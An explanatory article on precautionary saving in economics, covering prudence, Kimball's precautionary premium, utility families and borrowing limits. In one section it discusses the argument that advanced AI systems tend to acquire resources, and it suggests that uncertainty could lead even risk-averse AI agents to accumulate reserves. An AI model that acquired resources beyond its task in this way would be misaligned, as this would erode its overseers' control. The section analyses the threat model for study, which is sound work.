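# Precautionary saving: why uncertainty can make agents with diminishing returns accumulate more

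## What is precautionary saving?

Precautionary saving is the extra saving that an agent does because its future is uncertain. Economists developed the idea for households, and the standard example is a worker who puts money aside because next year's pay might fall short. But the theory applies to any agent that has to divide resources between now and later without knowing what it will receive later.

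Suppose an agent has 70 units of some resource today and will receive either 10 or 130 tomorrow, with equal chances, so 70 on average. It can carry over whatever it does not use, without loss or gain, and it cares about both days equally. If it were certain to receive 70 tomorrow, it would use all 70 today. With the uncertain income, an agent with ordinary preferences uses only 50 and saves 20. Those 20 units are its precautionary saving, since average income is the same in both cases and only the uncertainty can account for the difference.

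### Utility, diminishing returns and risk

A utility function, u, assigns a score to each outcome. The agent prefers the option with the higher expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average of the possible scores. The agent above has logarithmic utility, so using c units in a day scores ln c. For example, 10 units score 2.30, 70 score 4.25 and 130 score 4.87.

Marginal utility, u', is the utility gained from one more unit. For this agent it is 1/c, which is 0.1 at 10 units, 0.014 at 70 and 0.008 at 130. Each further unit adds less utility than the last, which is what "diminishing returns" means. The utility function is therefore concave, with a negative second derivative, u''.

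Risk aversion, the preference for a sure amount over a gamble with the same average, also comes from diminishing marginal utility. An equal chance of 10 or 130 units has an expected utility of 3.59, the same as about 36 units for certain. The agent would therefore trade the gamble for a sure 40, even though the gamble averages 70. An agent with constant marginal utility would accept no less than 70.

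The usual argument for supposing that an agent has a utility function is that an agent without one can lose resources and get nothing for them. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and who will spend time and energy driving in circles. This shows why such preferences are wasteful, but not that real agents lack them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, cautions that it may not be obvious that artificial agents are well described as maximizers of expected utility. The same goes for people. The mathematics describes an idealized agent, which real agents may or may not closely resemble.

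### The benchmark of a certain future

The agent saves 20 units because this makes one more unit worth as much today as it is on average tomorrow. If the agent saved nothing, one more unit would be worth 0.014 today. Tomorrow it would be worth 0.1 if the delivery turned out to be 10 and 0.008 if it turned out to be 130, an average of 0.054, so the agent would gain by moving units from today to tomorrow. When the agent saves 20, it uses 50 today, where one more unit is worth 0.02. Tomorrow it uses 30 or 150, where one more unit is worth 0.033 or 0.007, which also averages 0.02. The agent saves under uncertainty because the bad outcome raises the value of a unit by far more than the good outcome lowers it, a property called convex marginal utility.

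In general the agent chooses its saving s to maximize

u(y₀ − s) + beta × E[u(y₁ + R × s)]

where y₀ is what it has now, y₁ is what it will receive later, and E is the average over the possibilities. The discount factor beta is the weight it gives to later utility, and R is the gross return, the number of units it gets back for each unit saved. As Baiardi, Magnani and Menegatti (2019), in *The theory of precautionary saving*, set the comparison out, one solves this problem twice, once with y₁ uncertain and once with y₁ fixed at its average. Precautionary saving is the difference between the two answers.

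The subtraction matters because agents also save for other reasons. The results for the agent with logarithmic utility and 70 units today are as follows.

| Later income | Saving | Saving if later income were fixed at its average | Precautionary saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 for certain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 or 130, equal chances | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 30 for certain | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 10 or 70, equal chances | 22.2 | 15 | 7.2 |
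| 70 for certain, savings grow by 40% | 10 | 10 | 0 |

An agent that knows its income will drop to 30 saves 20 units, the same amount as the agent facing the gamble, so someone who watched only the first day could not tell them apart. But the agent with the known drop faces no uncertainty and saves only to spread its resources evenly, at 50 units a day.

Most everyday risks create both motives for saving. Losing a job or falling ill brings a possible loss with no matching chance of a gain, so the risk lowers average income as well as making income uncertain. Ventura and Horioka (2025), in *Do Non-Prudent Consumers Ever Engage in Precautionary Saving?*, show that any saver with diminishing returns responds to such a risk by saving more, which they call "intertemporal precautionary saving". When later income is 10 or 70, the agent saves about 22 units, but it would save 15 if it knew that later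 income would be 40, so only about 7 units count as precautionary by the stricter measure. A household that says it is saving in case of unemployment may be saving mostly because the risk lowers its average income.

High returns are another reason to save. If stored units grow by 40%, the agent saves 10 of its 70 units even when nothing is uncertain. A precautionary saver wants its reserve only for what it can do later, but some agents might want wealth for its own sake, as a miser does, and would keep holding it after every risk had vanished.

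In the benchmark, saving is also the agent's only protection against uncertainty. Suppose instead that the agent could sell, at a fair price, a promise to hand over 120 units if the delivery of 130 arrives. The chance of that is one half, so the promise sells for 60 units today. The agent uses its full 70 today, stores the 60, and has exactly 70 tomorrow whichever delivery comes. Ventura and Horioka work through similar examples and conclude that the usual link between preferences and precautionary saving breaks down once agents can trade such assets. That is right for recorded saving. But the agent in the example has given up nothing today and has really bought insurance, whereas the classical theory is about risks that an agent cannot insure.

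### Saving by agents that are not households

For a household, c is consumption in the everyday sense. For other agents, it is whatever they use up in pursuing their goals, and saving is whatever they leave unused and can still use later. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess robot, which needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money for chess books and tutors. The robot saves when it leaves part of its computing budget unused in an easy game in case the next one is hard.

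How well this works depends on the resource. R is above 1 for money, which earns interest, and below 1 for a battery, which slowly loses charge. An idle hour on a processor is lost unless the agent holds credits that it can redeem later. Time can't be stored, but an agent can finish part of a job early to leave some slack before a deadline. The theory covers all of these cases, but an agent whose resources spoil quickly has little use for a reserve, even if its future is very uncertain.

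Saving also differs somewhat from acquiring. An agent can enlarge its reserve by using less or by gathering more, but in the simple model the household can only use less, because it doesn't control its income. If an agent can gather resources, the motive that makes the household cut its spending could equally well make the agent gather more.

### From Leland to Kimball

Long before economists had a theory of saving under uncertainty, they had intuitions about it that seemed to conflict. Sandmo (1970), in *The Effect of Uncertainty on Saving Decisions*, begins with two of them. Kenneth Boulding expected a man with a safe job to save less than a man with an uncertain one. Alfred Marshall thought that insecurity had made people in earlier times thriftless, because a peasant who saw his small store "taken from him by a stronger hand" was a warning to his neighbours to enjoy what they had. Sandmo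 argued that the two men were discussing different risks. In Boulding's example, income is uncertain but savings are safe, so they serve as a buffer. In Marshall's, the savings themselves are at risk, so people who save more could also lose more.

The formal theory of Boulding's case starts with Leland's *Saving and Uncertainty* (1968), whose phrase "precautionary demand for saving" gave the subject its name. Leland compared an agent's saving under certain and uncertain income, and found that uncertainty makes a risk-averse agent save more only if the third derivative of utility, u''', is also positive. In a closely related result, Sandmo found that riskier income leads people to save more, as Boulding had supposed, if they become more willing to gamble on future consumption as their future consumption rises and their present consumption falls. The theory gave no general answer for Marshall's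 peasant, because two effects work in opposite directions.

From this, economists knew when precautionary saving happens but very little about how much of it to expect. Kimball (1989) supplied the measure in *Precautionary Saving in the Small and in the Large*, a working paper for a 1990 article. He noticed that the existing mathematics of risk aversion carries over almost unchanged if one replaces utility with the negative of marginal utility. He called the property this reveals "prudence", the propensity "to prepare and forearm oneself" against uncertainty. Risk aversion, by contrast, is how much one dislikes uncertainty and would avoid it if one could.

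Kimball's measure is the precautionary premium, the certain loss of future resources that would change saving as much as the risk does. For the agent facing 10 or 130 units, the premium is 40, because it saves as much as it would if it knew it would receive 30 units instead of the average of 70. With 20 units saved, the agent would give up only about 23 units of future resources to avoid the gamble. The gamble therefore affects its saving more than its dislike of the risk would suggest.

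### The question about AI

Precautionary saving is also relevant to an argument about artificial intelligence. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to acquire resources unless something counteracts the tendency, because more space, time, matter and energy help with almost any goal. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the general point as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals would seek some of the same means. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, concludes that even a machine whose only goal is to keep a single button pressed for as long as possible would build fortresses around the button and energy stores to maintain them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some formal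 support for the idea that agents converge on acquiring money, energy and compute, but cautions that treating these as useful for any goal "involves quite a bit of idealization".

None of this shows how much an agent would want, an objection that Thorstad presses. A natural reply is that returns diminish, so most goals may give an agent a reason to acquire resources, but one that soon weakens. Shulman, in *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*, argued that, apart from a narrow class of exceptions, very different utility functions lead to risk aversion over resources. Salamon, in *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, inferred that the drive Omohundro described is general but weaker than one might have expected. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes that companies train AIs to be risk-averse, so that an AI would take $40 for certain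 over an even chance of $100 or nothing. One utility function it considers is u(w) = 1 − exp(−0.01w), where w is wealth in dollars. The first $394 gives an agent with that function 98% of all the utility it could get from money, so it is hard to see why the agent would go to much trouble for more.

That picture leaves out uncertainty about whether the agent will still have its $394 tomorrow, or whether $394 will still buy what it needs. The agent with 70 units also has diminishing returns, and it saves nothing when it knows that another 70 is coming. If the delivery is uncertain, it saves more than a quarter of what it has, even though its utility function is the same. Diminishing returns make a surplus worth little to the agent, but they also mean that a shortfall loses it a lot of utility, which a reserve can prevent. So an AI could ordinarily have very little use for extra resources and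 still have a reason to accumulate some. The strength of that reason depends on the exact shape of the utility function and on what the agent is uncertain about.

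## Why is aversion to risk not enough to make an agent save more?

Saving does not make an uncertain income less uncertain. If an agent will receive either 150 or 50 units tomorrow and saves 10 today, it will have either 160 or 60, which are still 100 units apart. Even an intense dislike of the gamble does not by itself give the agent a reason to save more. It has a reason only if the gamble makes an extra unit tomorrow worth more to it, and risk aversion does not determine whether that happens.

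### The condition for saving

If savings earn nothing and the agent does not discount the future (R = 1 and beta = 1), an agent that has y₀ now and will receive y₁ later chooses its saving s to maximize

u(y₀ − s) + E[u(y₁ + s)]

Saving slightly more costs the agent u'(y₀ − s) per unit today and brings it E[u'(y₁ + s)] per unit, on average, tomorrow. At the best choice the two are equal:

u'(y₀ − s) = E[u'(y₁ + s)]

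Because returns diminish, raising s increases the left side and decreases the right side, so at most one level of saving satisfies the condition.

Suppose the agent knows it will receive the average, ȳ, and its best choice is to save s₀. Now add a risk e that averages zero, so that it will receive ȳ + e instead. At s₀, the marginal utility given up today by saving is unchanged. The marginal benefit was u'(ȳ + s₀) and is now E[u'(ȳ + s₀ + e)]. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function over a risk is at least as large as the function's value at the average outcome. So if u' is convex, the benefit now exceeds the utility given up today, and the agent saves more. If u' is a straight line, the benefit is unchanged and so is saving. If u' is concave, the agent saves less.

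An agent saves more in response to every zero-mean risk only if its marginal utility is convex throughout, which is the condition on u''' that Leland found. If u' is concave over some range, a zero-mean risk small enough to stay within that range will lower saving.

Risk aversion comes from the same inequality applied to u itself, and nothing in that determines which way u' bends.

### Three agents that dislike the same gamble

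Three agents each have 100 units today and will receive either 150 or 50 tomorrow, with equal chances. All three have diminishing returns and would save nothing if they were sure of receiving 100 tomorrow. The quadratic and cubic utility functions in the table make sense only below 200 units, because their marginal utility reaches zero at 200.

| Utility | Marginal utility at 50, 100 and 150 | Average of the values at 50 and 150 | Sure amount as good as the gamble | Saving |
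|---|---|---|---|---|
| ln c | 0.0200, 0.0100, 0.0067 | 0.0133 | 86.6 | 11.24 |
| c − c²/400 | 0.75, 0.50, 0.25 | 0.50 | 88.2 | 0 |
| c − c³/120,000 | 0.94, 0.75, 0.44 | 0.69 | 91.9 | −6.25 |

Each agent is risk-averse, because each would accept a sure amount well below 100 instead of the gamble. But only the logarithmic agent saves. For the quadratic agent, the bad outcome raises the value of an extra unit by 0.25 and the good outcome lowers it by the same amount, so the average value doesn't change. For the cubic agent, the bad outcome raises the value by about 0.19 and the good outcome lowers it by about 0.31. The gamble therefore makes an extra unit tomorrow worth less on average, so the cubic agent borrows 6.25 units against tomorrow and uses 106.25 today.

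The cubic agent minds this gamble the least of the three, but making it more risk-averse does not make it save more. With 68,400 in place of 120,000 in its utility function, it values the gamble at only 82.7 units, less than the logarithmic agent does, and still borrows exactly 6.25.

This is hard to believe at first, probably because people thinking about saving mostly have risks of loss in mind. Suppose the three agents will receive either 100 or 50 tomorrow, a possible loss with no possible gain to balance it. The logarithmic agent saves 15.9 units, the quadratic agent 12.5 and the cubic agent 10.7. All three save, as Ventura and Horioka's result implies, and the shape of marginal utility affects only how much. But if they knew they would receive 75, each would save 12.5. The uncertainty therefore adds 3.4 units to the logarithmic agent's saving, adds nothing to the quadratic agent's and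 takes 1.8 off the cubic agent's.

### Kimball's measure of prudence

Convexity gives the direction of the effect but not its size, which Kimball got from the mathematics of risk aversion. In the 1960s John Pratt and Kenneth Arrow had measured risk aversion by A = −u''/u' and related it to the risk premium, the sure loss that an agent dislikes as much as it dislikes the risk. With −u' in place of u, the counterpart of A is absolute prudence,

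P = −u'''/u''

and the counterpart of the risk premium is the precautionary premium, ψ, the sure loss that has the same effect on saving as the risk. It solves

u'(m − ψ) = E[u'(m + e)]

Here m is average consumption tomorrow, with the agent's saving included.

For small risks, one can find the premium by approximating both sides. If the risk has variance σ², the right side is about u'(m) + ½σ²u'''(m). The left side is about u'(m) − ψu''(m). Setting them equal gives

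ψ ≈ ½σ²P

or half the variance times absolute prudence, just as Pratt's risk premium is about half the variance times A.

The logarithmic agent has P = 2/c, which is 0.02 at 100 units. The gamble between 150 and 50 has a variance of 2,500, so the formula gives a premium of 1,250 × 0.02 = 25. An agent that expected to lose 25 units tomorrow would spread the loss evenly over the two days by saving 12.5. The logarithmic agent actually saves slightly less, 11.24, because saving gives it more to consume tomorrow, which lowers the premium. With 11.24 units saved, its average consumption tomorrow is 111.24, its prudence is 0.018, and its premium is 22.5, half of which is the 11.24 it saves.

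The other two agents show that A has little to do with whether an agent saves more. At 100 units, the quadratic agent has the same A as the logarithmic agent, 0.01, but its P is zero because its marginal utility is a straight line. The cubic agent has P = −1/c, so its premium is about −12.5 and its saving about −6.25. Changing the divisor from 120,000 to 68,400 raises the cubic agent's A at 100 units from 0.0067 to 0.0156 but does not change P, so the more risk-averse version borrows no less.

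The small-risk formula is only an approximation, but Kimball shows that if one agent's absolute prudence is higher than another's at every level of consumption, its premium is higher for every risk, however large. This follows directly from Pratt's theorem about risk aversion. But how much saving a given premium produces depends on how the agent divides a known loss between today and tomorrow.

Several risks together can have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose the logarithmic agent has 100 units on average tomorrow and will win or lose 25 units on a coin flip. Its precautionary premium is 6.25. With two independent flips of that size, the premium is 14.3, which is more than the 12.5 from adding the separate premiums. Kimball derives this from a result by Pratt and Richard Zeckhauser about risk premiums. It holds for any utility function whose derivatives alternate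 in sign, including the logarithm.

#### Preparing for a risk and turning away from it

Full insurance, which would guarantee the logarithmic agent 100 units tomorrow, illustrates Kimball's contrast between preparing for a risk and wanting to avoid it. The agent would pay at most about 12.2 units for this insurance, due tomorrow. At that price it is exactly as well off as with the gamble, but it uses 93.9 units today instead of 88.8. The insurance removes its reason to prepare, and paying for it reduces today's use by less than preparing did.

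This happens whenever the precautionary premium is larger than the risk premium. Differentiating the logarithm of A gives the relation between the two measures:

P = A − A'/A

If absolute risk aversion, A, falls as the agent gets richer, A' is negative and P is larger than A. If it rises, P is smaller than A and may be negative. Risk aversion that falls with wealth is therefore more than enough for prudence. Most economists think people's risk aversion does fall with wealth, because this makes richer investors put more money into risky assets.

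Carroll and Kimball (2006), in *Precautionary Saving and Precautionary Wealth*, explain why the link does not depend on the details of the model. Suppose an agent is offered just enough money to make it indifferent to taking a risk, and a little more wealth would make it willing. If extra wealth makes the risk more attractive, taking the risk must also make extra wealth more attractive. So the agent saves more after accepting the risk, even though the payment fully compensates for its dislike of the risk.

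### The worst loss as a ceiling

However prudent an agent is, its precautionary premium can't exceed the worst loss that the risk could bring. This follows from diminishing returns alone.

Let the worst outcome leave the agent with m − L, so that L is the largest possible loss relative to the average. Since u' is decreasing, an extra unit is worth most to the agent when it has least. Marginal utility is therefore no higher than u'(m − L) in any outcome, and its average can't be higher either:

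E[u'(m + e)] ≤ u'(m − L)

The left side equals u'(m − ψ) by the definition of the premium, so u'(m − ψ) ≤ u'(m − L). Since u' is decreasing, m − ψ ≥ m − L, so the premium ψ is at most L.

The agent never saves more than it would if it were certain of the worst outcome. An agent with 100 units today and a certain 50 tomorrow would save 25, so no agent with diminishing returns saves more than 25 when it could receive either 150 or 50 tomorrow. Very prudent agents come close to this limit. If utility is −1/c⁹, absolute prudence is 11/c, compared with 2/c for a logarithmic agent, and the agent saves 22.4 units.

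The ceiling can be far above what an agent actually saves if the worst outcome is very unlikely. Suppose the logarithmic agent has a 1% chance of receiving nothing tomorrow and otherwise receives 101, which keeps the average at 100. The worst loss is now 100 units. An agent that knew this loss was coming would save 50, while the logarithmic agent saves 6.6. The ceiling is useful mainly when the possible losses are small, because then the precautionary motive must also be small, whatever the utility function.

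### Choosing where a risk falls

*Putting Risk in its Proper Place* (Eeckhoudt and Schlesinger, 2005) defines prudence as a preference between two simple lotteries. This definition doesn't involve the third derivative of utility or an agent's saving, as the earlier ones did.

Suppose an agent has 100 units and could face two unwelcome things, a sure loss of 40 units and a coin flip to win or lose 50. In the first lottery, the agent has equal chances of facing only the loss, which leaves it with 60, or only the coin flip, which leaves it with 150 or 50. In the second lottery, it has equal chances of facing neither, which leaves it with 100, or both, which leaves it with 110 or 10. An agent is prudent if it prefers the first kind of lottery to the second whatever its wealth, the size of the loss and the zero-mean risk.

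The two lotteries have the same average, 80 units, and the same variance, 1,650. The quadratic agent considers only these two figures, so it values both lotteries at a sure 73.3. The logarithmic agent values the lottery that separates the loss and the risk at 72.1, and the one that combines them at only 57.6, mainly because the combined lottery can leave it with just 10. The cubic agent prefers the combined lottery, at 76.8 against 75.4. All three agents are risk-averse, yet they rank the lotteries differently, so risk aversion alone doesn't determine the choice.

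Eeckhoudt and Schlesinger also describe the choice as one about where to place a risk. The agent has an even chance of having 100 or 60 units and must accept the coin flip in one of the two cases. The logarithmic agent loses 0.14 units of utility from the flip at 100 units and 0.59 at 60, so it prefers to face the risk when it is richer. The quadratic agent loses 6.25 in either case. The cubic agent loses 6.25 at 100 units and 3.75 at 60, so it prefers to face the risk when it is poorer.

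This explains the saving behaviour of all three agents. An agent whose income tomorrow is uncertain can't choose when to face the risk, but it can choose how much wealth to have when it does. The logarithmic agent copes better with the gamble when it has more, so it moves units to the day of the gamble, while the cubic agent copes better when it has less and moves units away. The utility that an agent with wealth x loses to the risk is u(x) − E[u(x + e)]. This loss shrinks as x rises exactly when E[u'(x + e)] is above u'(x), which is the inequality from the saving problem.

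The lottery definition applies even to agents that do not maximize expected utility, and experimenters can offer people the choice directly. But it is easy to infer too much from it. Schneider and Sutter (2026), in *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior*, write that preferring to take a risk in the good state implies decreasing risk aversion. That is correct if risk aversion means the utility lost to a given risk, but not if it means A, the usual measure. A decreases only if u''' is larger than (u'')²/u', whereas prudence requires only that u''' be positive. For example, an agent with constant absolute risk aversion is prudent, and a given risk reduces its utility less as it gets richer. But it would always give up the same number of units to avoid the risk, because each unit also adds less to its utility as it gets richer.

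### Separating attitudes to risk from attitudes to time

In the standard model, the curvature of the utility function u determines both how much the agent dislikes variation between possible outcomes and how much it dislikes having more on one day than on another. An agent could have one dislike without the other. For example, it could hate gambles but be quite content to have plenty this year and little the next, if it knew exactly what was coming.

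Kimball and Weil (1992), in *Precautionary Saving and Consumption Smoothing Across Time and Possibilities*, therefore use separate functions for risk and time. The agent uses the risk function, v, to find M, the sure amount it considers as good as its uncertain consumption tomorrow. It then maximizes u(c₁) + U(M), where c₁ is consumption today and U is the agent's utility from a sure amount tomorrow. Relative risk aversion, γ, is −cv″(c)/v′(c). The same ratio for U, written ρ, measures how strongly the agent resists uneven consumption over time. In the standard model, γ and ρ are equal.

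For small risks, the strength of the precautionary motive, on the scale of relative prudence (c times P), becomes

γ(1 + ε/ρ)

where ε is the percentage by which absolute risk aversion falls when consumption rises by 1%. If relative risk aversion is constant, ε is 1, and the formula reduces to γ + 1 in the standard case. The logarithmic agent has γ = ρ = 1 and relative prudence 2.

Separating the two attitudes can greatly change relative prudence. Kimball and Weil imagine two economists. One thinks people have risk aversion of γ = 2 and resistance to uneven consumption of ρ = 18, while the other thinks γ = 18 and ρ = 2. If they had to use the standard model, which allows only one number for both attitudes, they might compromise on 6 and agree that relative prudence is 7. With separate numbers, the first economist should expect 2.11 and the second 27. (The paper's discussion attaches these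 results to the wrong economists, but its table is correct.) More risk aversion strengthens the precautionary motive in this example, while more resistance to uneven consumption weakens it. The standard model can't show these opposite effects because it always raises the two together.

Once attitude to risk is separated from utility over time, a small risk raises saving if the relative prudence of v is at least γ − ρ. When γ and ρ are equal, this is the earlier convexity condition that v''' not be negative. When they differ, the sign of v''' no longer determines whether saving rises, and even the quadratic agent's saving responds to risk. Suppose two agents have the same quadratic attitude to risk and, as before, each has 100 units today and either 150 or 50 tomorrow. The agent whose utility over time is −1/c saves 3.3 units, while the agent whose utility over time is the square root of c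 borrows 4.1.

The result about risk aversion that falls with wealth still holds when γ and ρ differ, because the argument from complementarity does not depend on their being equal. If the absolute risk aversion of v decreases with wealth, the precautionary premium is at least as large as the risk premium, whatever the agent's attitude to time. This assumes that an extra unit of saving becomes less valuable as the agent saves more, which Kimball and Weil show is true for most standard functions. If absolute risk aversion is constant, the two premiums are equal.

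The worst-loss ceiling does not hold in general. Take an agent with constant relative risk aversion γ = 3 and ρ = 0.5. Facing 150 or 50 tomorrow, it saves about 27.6 units, although it would save only 25 if it were sure of receiving 50. Each unit it saves makes the gamble easier to bear, so the sure equivalent of its position tomorrow rises by about 1.18 units. The extra 0.18 exists only because of the risk, and the agent saves more to get it because it doesn't much mind uneven consumption. Kimball and Weil also find that when ρ is below both 1 and γ, making an agent more risk-averse lowers its precautionary premium for some large risks.

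Other ways of modelling risk aversion link it more closely to saving. *Risk Aversion and Precautionary Savings in Dynamic Settings* proves that when income is uncertain, greater risk aversion always increases saving for agents that live forever and have monotone preferences. Roughly, an agent with monotone preferences never chooses a plan that turns out worse than another in every possible case. This is a reasonable requirement for a rational agent, but many of the preferences that Kimball and Weil study violate it, so some of the odd results may come from how their model represents risk aversion.

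According to an older result by Menahem Yaari, which Ventura and Horioka cite, agents that give bad outcomes more weight than their probability warrants do precautionary saving whatever the sign of u'''. For example, if the quadratic agent treats the even chance of receiving 50 as a 60% chance, an extra unit tomorrow seems to be worth 0.55 instead of 0.50, and it saves 5 units. Its aversion to risk now consists partly of exaggerating the bad outcome, which is when savings are worth most. For small risks this effect outweighs any lack of prudence, but for large ones it may not. With the same 60% weight, the cubic agent still borrows, but only 1.3 units instead of 6.25.

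## Do diminishing returns guarantee prudence?

Diminishing returns do not guarantee prudence. The cubic agent has diminishing returns but isn't prudent. This agent is odd, though, because beyond 200 units extra resources would make it worse off. Most of the utility functions that economists use make an agent prudent, and an agent that always wants more can hardly avoid being prudent at some level of wealth. Some circumstances, such as being unable to borrow, can also make an agent save as if it were prudent.

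### The main utility functions

The last column of the table shows how much each agent saves when it has 100 units today and is equally likely to receive 150 or 50 tomorrow. R and beta both equal 1.

| Utility | A | P | Sign of u''' | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, ln c | 1/c | 2/c | positive | 11.2 |
| CRRA, c^(1−γ)/(1−γ) | γ/c | (γ + 1)/c | positive | 14.8 if γ = 2 |
| CARA, 1 − exp(−αc) | α | α | positive | 6.0 if α = 0.01 |
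| −(200 − c)³, up to 200 units | 2/(200 − c) | 1/(200 − c) | positive | 6.25 |
| Quadratic, c − c²/400, up to 200 units | 1/(200 − c) | 0 | zero | 0 |
| Straight line to a cap | 0, except at the cap | undefined | zero, except at the cap | 20 or −20, depending on the cap |

All of these except the last belong to one family, called HARA (hyperbolic absolute risk aversion). Toda (2026), in *Conditional Impatience and Concavity of Consumption Functions*, writes the family as A = 1/(ac + b), where a and b are constants. His formulas imply that P = (a + 1) × A, so prudence is a fixed multiple of risk aversion. The constant a is 1 for the logarithm, 1/γ for CRRA, 0 for CARA, −1/2 for the function with the cube and −1 for the quadratic. Prudence is negative when a is below −1. When a is negative, marginal utility reaches zero at some finite level of consumption. So any agent in this family that always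 wants more must have an a of at least 0, which makes it at least as prudent as it is risk-averse.

The agent with a cap is harder to classify. An extra unit adds a constant amount of utility below the cap and nothing above it, so marginal utility is a step function, neither convex nor concave. If the cap is 80 units a day, the agent can't use 20 of today's units, so it saves them in case tomorrow brings only 50. It would not save a 21st unit, because it would lose a full unit of utility today for an even chance of gaining one tomorrow. If the cap is 120, the agent borrows 20 units and uses 120 today, because half the time an extra unit tomorrow would be useless. If it were certain to get 100 tomorrow, the agent would be indifferent, under either cap, between the plan described and saving nothing.

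### Bounded utility

An agent whose utility has an upper limit might seem to have little reason to save. De Donno and Menegatti (2022) point out in *On the relationship between comparisons of risk aversion of different orders* that decision theorists often assume such a limit. They assume it to avoid the St. Petersburg paradox, in which an agent with unbounded utility can find a gamble infinitely valuable.

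An upper bound on utility makes prudence more likely. If more is always better but total utility has a limit, marginal utility must approach zero without reaching it, so its decline must level off.

CARA utility is the standard example. With α = 0.01, utility never exceeds 1, and marginal utility halves every 69 units. Marginal utility falls by 0.005 over the first 69 units, by 0.0025 over the next 69, and so on, so it is convex everywhere. The agent saves 6.0 units in the table, and it would save the same 6.0 if it had 1,000 units today and either 1,050 or 950 tomorrow. At 1,000 units, it has 99.995% of its maximum daily utility, so an extra unit is worth almost nothing to it on either day. It still saves because its saving depends only on how the value of an extra unit today compares with the value of one tomorrow. But the gain from saving is so small that a tiny fixed cost would stop it.

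Economists who use CARA utility often let consumption fall below zero to simplify the mathematics, which makes little sense for a real agent. Muraviev and Wüthrich (2012), in *Exponential Utility with Non-Negative Consumption*, require consumption to be non-negative and prove that an investor with CARA utility consumes less today if its uninsurable future income becomes more variable while the average stays the same. But they assume that the investor starts with enough resources never to want negative consumption anyway, so we can learn little from the proof about CARA agents that have almost nothing.

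### Why wanting more leads to prudence

Marginal utility that never levels off must eventually reach zero. Suppose that an agent always wants more, has diminishing returns, and is not prudent at any level above some c₀, so that u''' is zero or negative there. Its marginal utility is already falling at c₀, and from then on it never falls more slowly. It therefore can't rise above the straight line

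u'(c₀) + u''(c₀) × (c − c₀)

which reaches zero at c₀ + 1/A, with A measured at c₀. At that point, at the latest, the agent stops wanting more, which contradicts the assumption that it always does.

For the quadratic agent at 100 units, A is 0.01, so the line reaches zero at 200, as does the agent's marginal utility. For the cubic agent, the line reaches zero at 250, but marginal utility reaches zero at 200.

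Menegatti (2000), in *On the conditions for existence of precautionary savings*, a working paper for a 2001 article, concluded that a risk-averse agent that always wants more will do precautionary saving if each of the first three derivatives of its utility keeps the same sign at every level of consumption. This condition removes the need to assume separately that u''' is positive. Baiardi and colleagues note that the result also requires utility to be defined over an unlimited range of wealth.

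The implication also runs the other way. *New results on the relationship among risk aversion, prudence and temperance* (Menegatti, 2014) shows that if more is always better and marginal utility is bounded, a prudent agent must be risk-averse, and an agent that is imprudent at every level must like risk. The reason is similar. Convex marginal utility that rose anywhere would keep rising without bound, and concave marginal utility that fell anywhere would eventually reach zero, at which point more would no longer be better.

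The argument relies on the assumption that u''' has the same sign everywhere. Without it, the argument shows only that an agent can't be imprudent at every level above some point. Suppose the cubic agent's marginal utility is changed above 150 units so that it declines exponentially from there, as with CARA, and never reaches zero. This agent always wants more and always has diminishing returns. Facing 150 or 50 tomorrow, it still borrows 6.25 units, because after borrowing it has less than 150 in every case, where its marginal utility is unchanged. But with 400 units today and either 450 or 350 tomorrow, it saves 9.6.

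De Donno and Menegatti defend the unlimited range by explaining that the agent only needs preferences about every finite amount and never has to become infinitely rich. Theorists also usually want results that hold whatever amounts a risk might involve. This defense is reasonable for a general theorem, but a particular agent's saving depends on the shape of its utility over the amounts it might actually have, and the argument doesn't establish that shape.

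They also call it standard to assume that agents always want more. This is plausible for a household, since money buys many different things, but less plausible for an agent with a goal it can complete, such as filling a tank, because the agent has no use for more water once the tank is full. Three of the agents discussed so far stop wanting more at exactly 200 units and have diminishing returns up to that point. Yet uncertainty makes the agent with utility −(200 − c)³ save, leaves the quadratic agent's saving unchanged and makes the cubic agent borrow. Diminishing returns alone therefore do not determine whether an agent that can have enough is prudent.

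### Agents that cannot borrow

An agent without prudence may still save against uncertainty if it cannot borrow. Suppose the quadratic agent lives for three days. It receives 100 units on day one, either 150 or 50 on day two, and 100 on day three. If it can borrow freely, it saves nothing on day one. If it then receives only 50 units on day two, it borrows 25 against day three and consumes 75 on each of those two days.

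Now suppose the agent can't borrow. If day two brings 150, it still spreads the gain and consumes 125 on each of the last two days. If day two brings 50, it can consume only 50 that day. An extra unit on day two is worth 0.375 in the good case and 0.75 in the bad case, an average of 0.56. If day two were certain to bring 100, the extra unit would be worth only 0.50. So the agent saves 7.1 units on day one, although its own prudence is zero. The cubic agent, which would borrow 2.1 units if it could borrow freely, now saves 3.0. *Two Observations on Risk and Precautionary Saving* (Ventura and Horioka, 2025) likewise gives an example in which risk-averse consumers who are not prudent save against a risk with both gains and losses.

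Carroll, Holm and Kimball (2020), in *Liquidity Constraints and Precautionary Saving*, explain why this happens. They start from the consumption function c(m), the amount an agent consumes when it has m units available. On day two, the quadratic agent consumes all of any extra unit if it has less than 100, and half of it if it has more. The slope of its consumption function therefore falls from 1 to 1/2 at 100, which makes the function concave.

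The next step is the value function, V(m), the total utility the agent can expect from now on if it has m units and uses them as well as it can. Since the agent can always consume an extra unit at once, the value of that unit is V'(m) = u'(c(m)). Differentiating this twice more gives the prudence of the value function:

−V'''/V'' = P × c' − c''/c'

Here P is the agent's ordinary prudence at its current consumption, and c' is the share of an extra unit that it consumes immediately. If the consumption function is concave, c'' is negative, so the last term adds prudence even when P is zero. The agent's response today to a risk tomorrow depends on the prudence of V, not of u.

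For the quadratic agent, all the added prudence is at the bend, so a risk affects its saving only if it could move the agent past that point. A borrowing limit has a wider effect on an agent that is already prudent. If P does not rise with consumption, the limit increases the prudence of V at every level below the bend, because the agent consumes less there and consumes a larger share of each extra unit.

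With HARA utility and nonnegative prudence, the concavity also extends to earlier periods, so an agent may save today because of a borrowing limit it might hit only years from now. Carroll and colleagues think this could explain why many households say they save mainly as a precaution, though relatively few report ever having been unable to borrow.

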